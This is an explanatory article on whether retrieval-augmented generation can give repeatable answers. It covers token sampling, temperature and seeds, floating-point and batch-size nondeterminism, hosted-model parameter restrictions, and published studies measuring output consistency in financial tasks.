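# Can Retrieval-Augmented Generation Guarantee Consistent Answers?

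## What would it mean for the answer to be uniquely determined?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A program searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and those passages. The model writes an answer from the passages. Companies use RAG to let staff and customers ask about policies, manuals and filings that the model did not see in training, or that have changed since.

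*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which ran small open models through the same multiple-choice benchmarks ten times, notes that developers often wrongly assume models will answer consistently by default. The assumption is even more tempting with RAG when the documents haven't changed, because the model seems only to have to find the answer in the text it is given.

### From a document to an answer

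Suppose that a bank keeps its rules on fee refunds in a short document. Before any customer asks anything, a program splits the document into passages, chunks of text that the system will store and retrieve as units. This document yields five. (The last column comes into play in a moment, and its numbers are invented.)

| Passage | Text | Closeness to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers can claim back a late-payment fee within 30 days of the charge. | 0.84 |
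| 2 | To claim a refund, use the app or visit a branch. | 0.80 |
| 3 | Holders of a Premier account have 60 days instead of 30. | 0.75 |
| 4 | The bank pays approved refunds within five working days. | 0.74 |
| 5 | The bank does not refund currency-conversion fees. | 0.61 |

A neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. The program stores the embeddings in an index, a data structure that it later searches.

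Now a customer writes, "You charged me a late fee six weeks ago. Can I still get it back?" The same embedding model turns the question into an embedding, and the retriever, which selects passages, looks for the k passages with the nearest embeddings, called the top-k. With k set to 3, it returns passages 1, 2 and 3, and passage 4 misses the cutoff by a hundredth. A computer can easily compare the question with all five passages. With millions of passages, many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is fast but may miss some of the closest embeddings.

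A working system has the same parts on a larger scale. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland cut Wikipedia articles into 512-token passages and retrieved the top five for each question. A token, the unit a language model reads and writes, is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

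The program then assembles the prompt, a single text that contains some instructions, the three passages one after another, and the question. This goes to the generator, the language model that writes the answer, and the generator works one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out the arithmetic. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

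p(token i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the size of the vocabulary. In their toy example a customer-support system has only four possible next tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and these become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software then either takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the model starts again on the longer text. Each token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, so one early difference can send the rest of the answer somewhere else. There is plenty of room for it to go: with a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of just twenty tokens.

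A good answer for this customer would be that the refund is still open to Premier account holders, while everyone else had 30 days.

### The claim, and what it leaves out

The whole pipeline fits in two lines:

```
passages = R(question; embedding model, index)
answer   = G(question, ordered passages;
             model weights, sampler state, execution conditions)
```

R is the retriever and G the generator. What stands before each semicolon is the material they work on, and what stands after it is the set-up under which they do the work. The claim under test is that fixing the question and the documents fixes the answer. Set against the two lines, that claim is silent about:

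- the embedding model, which determines which texts count as close. With a different one, passages 3 and 4 could easily trade places;
- the index, since the same documents give different indexes depending on how the program cuts them up and builds the search structure;
- the order in which the passages stand in the prompt, which can affect the answer even when the passages themselves do not change;
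- the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the generator, which a provider may replace without changing the model's name;
- the sampler state, meaning the seed and settings that fix which random token choices the software makes;
- the execution conditions: the hardware, the software libraries and the other requests that the server happens to compute at the same time, all of which can alter the rounding of the arithmetic.

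Once every item on that list is fixed, the answer is unique almost by definition. In Hydari and Iqbal's formal account, the output is a draw from a probability distribution as long as the state of the random-number generator is not fixed. If that state is fixed along with the weights, the prompt, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, the output becomes an ordinary function of them, with only one possible value. So whether RAG is deterministic depends on what is held constant, and by whom.

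Whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochastic CHAOS*. A server usually computes many users' requests together in a batch. If the input is the entire batch, the server may be deterministic. But a user who sees only their own request can still get different answers to the same prompt when the rest of the batch changes. Joshi and colleagues take the user's point of view, and the claim about RAG has to be read the same way. The customer controls the question and the bank controls the documents, but if the bank rents its model from a provider, neither controls much of the rest.

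### Four kinds of sameness

"The same answer" is also ambiguous. In its strictest sense, it means identical bits. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as requiring the whole output and, implicitly, every intermediate number the computer produced to be identical. Identical text is a weaker condition, because the customer can read the same characters even when the underlying probabilities differ.

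*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted models that choose the better of two answers, sending each the same questions on 50 benchmark items twice. Four models made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. But the probabilities usually shifted between the two calls, by 0.007 to 0.039 on average depending on the model and by as much as 0.111. Only one model returned bit-identical probabilities for every request.

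A still weaker requirement is that every answer contain the same information, even if the wording differs. For example, a customer learns the same thing from "You can claim within 30 days" and "The deadline is 30 days after the charge."

These three properties describe whether answers agree with each other. None of them guarantees correctness, which is agreement with the facts, or at least with the documents.

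In the first sense, the answer is uniquely determined if the output is identical bit for bit. If the bank fixes every argument of R and G, but its embedding model scores passage 4 a hundredth above passage 3 instead of below it, the passage about Premier accounts never reaches the generator. A Premier customer who asks after six weeks will probably be told that the deadline has passed, and will get the identical answer every time they ask.

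In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each of them ten times to pick out genes. On one task, a ranking of borderline cases, each model returned the same set of genes in all ten of its runs. Riasat then scored each set against the result of a standard statistical procedure, from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (the same set). Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0.00. The models' sets differed from one another, so at most one of them could be right.

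Answers that give the same information in different words can also all be wrong. A Premier customer might phrase the question five ways and be wrongly told each time that the 30 days are over.

Repeatability is still some evidence of correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of AI agents on multi-step tasks, accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions across its runs, and 41–65% where it followed four or more. Much of this gap comes from task difficulty, because easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behaviour and right answers. The pattern did not hold on hard tasks. Of the 61 combinations of a model and a hard task with consistent behaviour, the automatic scorer marked 52 wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in an unexpected wording, which leaves about 36 cases in which the agent behaved consistently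 but answered wrongly.

Answers can also differ and still be correct. A system asked how to avoid late fees might recommend direct debit one day and payment reminders the next, and both are good advice.

### Measuring agreement

The exact-match rate is the share of answers that agree character for character. In *LLM Output Drift*, a study of language models in financial work, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) compute it from the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Two answers match when the result is zero. The rate depends on whether one counts answers or pairs of answers. If nine of ten answers are identical, 90% match the most common answer, but only 36 of the 45 possible pairs match, which is 80%.

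Khatchadourian and Franco ran each test 16 times, and where all 16 answers agreed, they report a 95% confidence interval from 80.6% to 100%. A perfect score over 16 runs could therefore come from a system that deviates nearly one time in five. A guarantee has to come from the way the system works, because no number of identical runs can provide one.

They also count what they call factual drift, where two answers cite different sources or give a number that differs by more than 5%. "30 days" against "60 days" would count, but a change of phrasing alone would not.

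The usual measure for retrieved passages is Jaccard overlap, the number of passages that two result lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If one run returns passages 1, 2 and 3 and another returns 1, 2 and 4, the lists share two passages out of four, so the overlap is 0.5 even though only one of the three passages changed. In a list of five, one replacement lowers the overlap to 4/6, or 0.67.

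Jaccard overlap ignores order. Kendall's tau measures order and nothing else. It goes through every pair of passages and asks whether the two lists rank the pair the same way round (concordant) or the opposite way (discordant). The formula, as *ARES* (2023), a framework for evaluating RAG systems, gives it, is:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. If one run returns passages 1, 2, 3 and the next returns 1, 3, 2, two pairs of passages keep their order and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau changes in large steps on short lists, with only four possible values for three passages, and *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments* (2020) recommends reading it together with the size of the overlap.

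An experiment by Wang, Tallent and their co-workers (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, shows why. They recorded the top 50 results for 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920, and ran the queries again. About 80% of the original results remained, and tau was exactly 1.000 because those documents had kept their relative order. This is expected, since adding a document does not change the distance between a query and an existing document. Tau therefore did not reflect the loss of about a fifth of the results.

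Judged semantic agreement counts two answers as consistent if they convey the same information, even in different words. A second language model, the judge, compares each pair of answers, and the score is the average of its verdicts. The result can depend heavily on whether one uses this measure or compares wording. In the Capital One and Maryland experiments, one set of answers to reworded, open-ended questions scored 8.6 out of 100 for shared wording and 62.8 with a judge. The judge's own verdicts may also vary a little from call to call.

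### Who needs the same answer twice

One reason to want repeatable answers is fairness between customers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses the example of a customer-service assistant that gives different instructions to two people, one who asks how to close a savings account and another who asks for the steps to shut one down. Two people with the same rights would then get different service because they worded the question differently. They need the same information, though not in identical sentences.

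Debugging is more demanding, because an engineer investigating a wrong answer wants to rerun the request and see whether the retriever missed a passage or the generator misread one. That is hard if the error does not recur. Joshi and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of determinism, grant that bitwise identity is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update has not broken anything) and certain scientific audits.

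Khatchadourian and Franco write that regulators demand proof of identical outputs from repeated runs, but the official texts are milder. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms may want to store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. This is advice about record-keeping. An auditor can read in a log what the system told the customer without generating the answer again. US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left generative AI outside its scope, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

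The closest thing to an official request for repeatability is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding. The consultation version of June 2026 lists "stability" among the dimensions of performance that institutions often assess, which includes whether the same query produces different outputs at different times. In an example close to RAG, an institution uses a language model to retrieve and summarise documents, and its staff run the same query several times, hours or days apart, to confirm that the output is similar. A system that worded its answer differently each time could pass this check, since the outputs only need to be similar.

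Joshi and colleagues object to pursuing a single fixed output at all. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over answers, and that developers who only ever look at one answer per prompt will miss the rare bad ones. This is a strong argument about testing: if one draw in fifty gives a customer a false answer, a test with one fixed seed will most likely miss it. The argument has less force against a bank that uses the same fixed seed with its customers, because they get the answer it tested, provided that everything else in the two lines above also stays fixed.

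## Does grounding in documents remove the randomness of sampling?

Grounding a model means giving it passages to answer from. This can make a single token, such as the 30 in "30 days", almost certain. But unless the software decodes greedily, it still samples every token, and most answers contain many tokens that the passages do not determine.

### How the software draws a token

Before it applies softmax, the software divides every logit by the temperature T:

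p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 1 leaves them unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability, and a higher temperature narrows the gaps. Dividing by zero is impossible, so programs use greedy decoding when T = 0.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Two runs agree if both draw the first token or both draw the second, which happens with probability 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607. At T = 0.2 the logits become 10 and 5, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007, and the runs agree with probability 0.987.

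That figure is for one choice. If an answer contains 100 such choices, two runs agree on all of them only about 26% of the time, or about 2 times in 10^22 at T = 1. In real answers, some choices are more certain than others. The second half of a long word is nearly certain, while the first word of a sentence may have a dozen plausible candidates. Still, small chances of disagreement add up over many tokens, so a temperature that looks safe for one token can be unsafe for a paragraph.

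Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With top-k set to 2, the first two remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to 0.759 and 0.241. With top-p set to 0.9, three tokens remain. With top-p set to 0.5, only the first remains, but the same setting would keep five tokens at a step where ten tokens each had a probability of 0.1. A low top-p therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer, whereas setting top-k to 1 has the same effect as greedy decoding.

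Developers have a reason not to always use greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues cite Holtzman and others, who found that greedy decoding often produces repetitive, degenerate text and that nucleus sampling comes closer to the quality of human writing.

The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting value, the seed. For each token, the formula produces a number between 0 and 1. In the two-token example, any number below 0.731 selects the first token and any other number selects the second. Two runs that start from the same seed get the same numbers, so they select the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same, even at T = 1.

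A fixed seed may not reproduce an answer if the probabilities change slightly. If the first token's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.729, a draw of 0.730 now selects the second token. The seed also controls only the draw. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it cannot keep a database row fixed or force a hosted service to compute under the same hidden conditions. Even when the seed works, it preserves one arbitrary draw, so if that draw produced an answer with a 27% chance, every rerun will produce it too. Another customer who words the question differently changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities, so the same random numbers may well select a different answer.

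### What a passage settles

Without passages, a model asked how long the bank's customers have to reclaim a late fee would have to rely on its training data. Different banks have different deadlines in that data, so the model would spread the probability over several numbers. With passage 1 in the prompt ("within 30 days of the charge"), it should put nearly all the probability on 30.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model computes a vector from its whole context, including the retrieved passages, and scores each candidate token by how well the token's fixed vector matches it. The same token can therefore score high in one context and low in another. Suppose the passage gives "30" a logit lead of 8 over the next most likely token. At T = 1 its probability is then 0.9997, and two runs that each made 100 such choices would agree on all of them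 94% of the time.

Few choices in an answer are that lopsided. A reply to the customer who was charged six weeks ago might open with "Unfortunately", "Yes, if" or "That depends", all compatible with the passages. The opening can affect the substance as well as the wording. "Unfortunately" leads naturally to the 30-day rule in passage 1, and "That depends" leads to the 60 days for Premier accounts in passage 3. The customer didn't mention the type of account, so the prompt doesn't determine which passage should come first or whether the answer needs both. If the bank wants citations, the model must also choose whether to cite passage 1 alone or both passages.

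How much the retrieved passages leave open to variation depends on the question. Two sample prompts in the IBM study by Khatchadourian and Franco illustrate this. One is a request for JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023, which is a single figure. The other is a request for Citigroup's primary risk factors. An annual report contains far more of these than an answer can list, so the model has to pick some, order them and phrase them. Both are RAG prompts that require a citation, but the passages constrain the first answer much more tightly than the second.

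Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities change because of small numerical disturbances on the server, which are a separate source of variation from the random draw. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on questions from a standard benchmark, computing each question together with different sets of other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. A random draw is also least predictable when no token is close to certain, so a passage that makes a token nearly certain protects it against both sources of variation. Fu and colleagues add that shorter answers are potentially less affected. By the same reasoning, an answer of "30 days" should be steadier than a paragraph about the refund policy.

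### The IBM study

Khatchadourian and Franco gave five models three kinds of financial task. In the RAG task, the models answered questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, each 1.4 to 1.7 million characters long. In the text-to-SQL task, they turned a request such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into a query in SQL, the standard database language. In the summary task, they wrote short client messages in a fixed format, with a disclaimer that had to match a template exactly.

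Four of the models ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx.ai. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, ran through Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. The researchers ran each model on each task 16 times at T = 0 and 16 times at T = 0.2, for 480 runs in total. A sorting rule kept the passages in a fixed order. The figures below are the percentages of runs with character-for-character identical output, first at T = 0 and then at T = 0.2.

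| Model | RAG | Text-to-SQL | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (local) | 100 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 → 87.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 → 25 | 100 → 100 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 → 12.5 | 12.5 → 31.3 | 12.5 → 12.5 |

According to the study's abstract, SQL stayed stable at T = 0.2 and RAG answers were 25–75% identical. In the detailed results, the RAG range is wider, at 12.5–87.5%, and SQL was stable for only four of the five models.

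Slight randomness left the SQL of four models unchanged but reduced the consistency of their RAG answers by between 12.5 and 44 percentage points. There are only a few sensible ways to write a query that adds up one column, so the most likely token probably leads by a wide margin at almost every step. The summaries complicate this explanation, because three models produced them identically at T = 0.2 even though they were in ordinary English. Free text can therefore stay consistent, at least when it is short and follows a template.

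Some of the drift in the RAG answers was in the facts. For Qwen at T = 0.2, the researchers report that up to 37.5% of runs had a different citation or a materially different number, depending on how many requests they sent at once.

The drop at T = 0.2 is hard to attribute to the random draw alone, because the researchers say they used "fixed seed(s)". If all 16 runs had shared a seed and nothing else had changed, the outputs at T = 0.2 should have been identical too. Either the runs used different seeds, the seed did not take effect, or something else on the server varied.

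The other limitation is the sample size. With Qwen on the RAG task at T = 0.2, 56% of runs were identical when requests arrived one at a time, 94% when four arrived together and 56% again with sixteen. There is no obvious reason for four to be best, and the difference may be mostly noise. The project's accounts also differ. IBM's *Research Papers*, the project's web page of results, lists Qwen's RAG consistency at T = 0 as 93.75%, or 15 of 16 runs, while the paper reports 100%. At T = 1, the page lists 18.75% for Qwen, or 3 of 16 runs.

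*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up with a larger set of measurements, found a similar pattern across tasks, with average consistency at T = 0 of 92.7% for SQL, 90.1% for summaries and 75.9% for RAG. Results varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 points. These studies compare RAG with other tasks, so they don't show how consistent answers to the same questions would have been without any passages. They do show that a model given documents can be less consistent than a model writing a database query.

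### Does a model's size explain the difference?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that consistency falls as models grow, and they recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. At T = 0, the two smallest models were perfectly consistent, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was not perfectly consistent on any task. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 36.0%, while the small models' interval starts at 80.6%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

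But this gap rests on a single large model, and the evidence from models between the extremes is weak. On the RAG task, Llama-3.3-70B's outputs matched in 12 of 16 runs and Qwen's in all 16. The researchers apply Fisher's exact test to the most extreme pair of models. For Llama and Qwen, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Mistral-Medium, which they list as having more than 40 billion parameters, was less consistent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the SQL task, every model except GPT-OSS-120B was 100% consistent.

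The models differ in more than size. In the follow-up, Khatchadourian describes the least consistent group as models that use a mixture of experts or reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, and Hydari and Iqbal list the resulting load effects among the ways a server can alter token probabilities. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the longer text gives two runs more places to diverge. Either property could make GPT-OSS-120B unstable even if its size had no effect.

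The follow-up also contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Khatchadourian placed Granite-3-8B in the fully consistent group when it ran locally on Ollama, but in the group with 50–90% consistency when it ran on watsonx.ai. He attributes the difference to variance in the cloud service. Model size was the same in both cases, so the serving system must account for the change, unless the two copies differed slightly. The watsonx.ai result also conflicts with the first study, in which Granite reached 100% on the same service.

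GPT-OSS-20B was also fully consistent. It ran locally, so it differed from GPT-OSS-120B in both size and server, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together averaged 88.5%, compared with 73.4% for the group that included Llama-3.3-70B and the cloud-hosted Granite. Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for these models, but neither is likely to be small.

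Fu and colleagues found similar fluctuations in token probabilities across the four models they tested. They infer that some models produce more stable text than others because of how often they are nearly certain of the next token and how long their answers are. The models were all of similar size, so the results don't show what happens at 120 billion parameters. A proper test would compare several sizes of one model family, using the same server, software and number of runs.

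More runs give more chances to see a difference between answers. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. In his tests of AI agents, he ran the local models eight times per case and the hosted ones three times, so the comparison favors the hosted ones.

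I would not choose a small model for a bank on the strength of these results.

A bank that needs repeatable answers would learn more from testing its candidate models on its own questions and on the server it plans to use.

### Which settings do the providers still offer?

Developers can no longer set the temperature on many of the leading hosted models of late 2026, so they cannot follow the advice to set it to zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, and Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language page on configuring Gemini models, describe the change. The documentation of LiteLLM and OpenRouter, which pass developers' requests on to many providers, describes the restrictions for Anthropic's Claude models.

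| Model | Temperature and top-p | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" | OpenAI |
| Latest general-use Gemini models | Not supported | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Any value other than the default causes an error | LiteLLM |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ignored | OpenRouter |

The restrictions on temperature mostly apply to models that reason. OpenAI lets developers adjust how much a model reasons, but it accepts a temperature only when reasoning is off, and the two strongest models on its list do not allow that. Reasoning can't be switched off in Claude Fable 5.1 either, since Anthropic describes its thinking as always on. A bank that wants greedy decoding from a hosted model therefore often has to settle for a less capable one.

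A developer who gets an error message learns that a setting has no effect. If the service ignores the setting instead, a program can keep sending a temperature of zero and receive sampled answers. Logs can also be misleading. In Khatchadourian's agent tests, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests to Anthropic's models left the temperature out, so those results describe the provider's default setting.

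OpenAI has never firmly promised that setting a seed will make outputs repeatable. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the seed for two models and offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". It also introduced a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes the systems that run a model. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. It says that the system will make a best effort but that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI steers new projects towards a newer interface, Responses, and a developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports finding no seed setting there.

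Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* likewise offers a best effort with no guarantee for Gemini, and warns that changing the temperature can change the response even with the same seed. The sample code in the Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, still sets a temperature of zero and a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so support for these settings seems to depend on the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, adds that a higher limit on answer length generally makes responses less deterministic even with a seed. This fits the arithmetic above, because two runs have more chances to diverge in a longer answer.

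Someone who runs an open model on their own server keeps all of these controls. They can remove the randomness of sampling by decoding greedily or recording the seed.

### Is the variation worth keeping?

Removing the randomness also discards information. Suppose the bank's system answers the customer's question ten times. Six answers say the deadline has passed, three say it depends on the type of account, and one says the refund is still available to everyone. The disagreement suggests that some information is missing, in this case the type of account, and a well-designed system could ask for it. Greedy decoding would return a single answer, with no sign that the model could easily have given a different one.

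A measure called semantic entropy puts a number on this. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …)

where p_1, p_2 and so on are the shares of the answers in each group. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is about 0.90. If all ten answers mean the same, H is zero, however much their wording differs. A high value is a warning that the model may be making something up or that the question is ambiguous.

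The measure can miss errors caused by retrieval. If the retriever misses the passage about Premier accounts, all ten answers will probably say 30 days, and H will be zero even though the answer is wrong. The measure also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to generate ten answers and compare them. Fu and colleagues suggest a lighter check for numerical instability, inspecting the token probabilities of a single run. In its guide, however, OpenAI tells developers to also remove the request for token probabilities when reasoning is on. With GPT-6 Astra, a developer who wants to know how uncertain an answer was has to ask the question more than once.

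Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case for variation. They report that models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when it is reworded or reordered, and that a single deterministic run hides this. They also defend methods that use variation to get better answers, such as self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and the most common result is chosen. Greedy decoding makes this pointless because every attempt is the same. They add that a prompt that gets past a deterministic model's safeguards once will do so every time.

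Taking a majority vote over several samples can make answers more repeatable. If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability 0.731, two single runs agree 61% of the time. If each run instead takes the majority of five samples, the more likely answer is chosen 88% of the time, and two runs agree about 78% of the time. Khatchadourian and Franco, who want identical outputs, recommend requiring agreement across several runs before a high-stakes decision goes ahead.

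Khatchadourian and Franco begin the auditors' case with credit. A bank has to show that two applicants with identical profiles get identical decisions, and it may have to reproduce a decision months later. In the follow-up, Khatchadourian also argues that nobody can properly validate the accuracy of a system whose outputs vary, since a test result may not reflect what happens in use. He suggests that, where audits are critical, consistent errors may be preferable to accurate but unpredictable behaviour. He has a point, because if a system gives every customer in the same position the same wrong answer, the bank can work out whom it misled and write to all of them, whereas it would have to search its logs if the system misled one customer in twenty at random.

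Varying outputs can still be validated, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of their error rate. Khatchadourian calculates that the least consistent models need 3.7 times as many validation samples as the most consistent ones. He considers this impractical, but validation would still be possible.

Across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, he also found no significant correlation between how often a model repeated its decisions and how often it was right (r = −0.11, 95% interval −0.49 to 0.31). For each of 50 compliance alerts, Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision in all eight runs, but it was right on 38% of them. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, which explains much of its consistency.

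The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the evidence in Joshi and colleagues' paper counts against looking at only one output per prompt. A server can compute deterministically and still sample. A bank that runs its own model could draw ten answers under ten recorded seeds, measure how much they disagree, and send the customer one of them. An auditor could later rerun all ten. Like greedy decoding, this works only if the model produces the same logits on every run.

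## Why can answers differ even at temperature zero?

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so two runs can differ only if their logits differ. The weights and the prompt are the same in every run, but the model's arithmetic is inexact, and its small errors depend on conditions that the customer can't see. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

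### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the result is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,008, but both results follow the rules of the format.

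Language models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total of 1.0078. If the 1 comes second, each small number is rounded away and the total is 1. Float16 keeps ten binary digits and float32 keeps 23. In float32 both orders give the same total here, but the order still changes the last digits when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

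A model adds up thousands of products to get each of its intermediate numbers, and these can be added in many different orders. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He shuffled and added the same eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, though their exact sum is zero.

### What changes the order?

Rounding errors can make the same request give different answers only if the order of addition changes between runs, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors.

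The older explanation is that the additions happen in a random order. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. If each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which cores finish first. As an example of this view, Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues, who write that parallel threads can give different results depending on execution order.

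Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-identical results every time. The GPU programs that do the adding, called kernels, generally avoid shared totals. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores each compute a fixed part and the program combines the parts in a fixed order. A few operations still use shared totals, but the only one common in language models is used in training.

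The order does depend on how much work arrives together. If a server is computing 500 sums on 100 cores, it can give each core whole sums. With a single sum, that would leave 99 cores idle, so a fast kernel splits the sum between cores. In the three-digit example, one core adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right always gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another takes the two 4s, the combined result is always 1,010.

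The number of requests in a batch therefore affects the rounding of every request in it, even though no information passes between them. He multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so single products reached a million. A customer who writes to the bank at noon shares the server with more people than one who writes at 3 a.m., which can change the last digits of the logits. Hydari and Iqbal explain that many servers add and remove requests while generating tokens, so the batch may change partway through an answer.

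Later measurements support this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same top tokens. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also produced exactly the same statistics, including the number of changed tokens, which random timing would be unlikely to produce. On Apple's GPU software, the same kind of operation gave bit-identical results regardless of batch size, so the dependence on batch size comes from how programmers write the kernels and is not inherent to floating-point arithmetic.

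Very large models need several GPUs, and He's argument leaves out the additions that combine results across them. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

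All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this difference did not make any of the answers wrong. Later differences brought the total to 80 distinct versions.

When the kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the best evidence that batching caused the differences, although it comes from one model and one prompt.

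### When does a rounding error change a word?

Most rounding errors have no effect on the text, because the highest logit stays the highest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty write the condition in terms of the gap between the two best logits and the disturbance, which is the amount by which batching changes that gap:

```
gap = highest logit − second-highest logit
the top token flips if:  gap + disturbance < 0
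```

If rounding changes each logit by at most ε, it can lower the highest logit by ε and raise the second-highest by ε, which narrows the gap between them by 2ε. Rounding therefore can't change which token is chosen if the gap is larger than 2ε.

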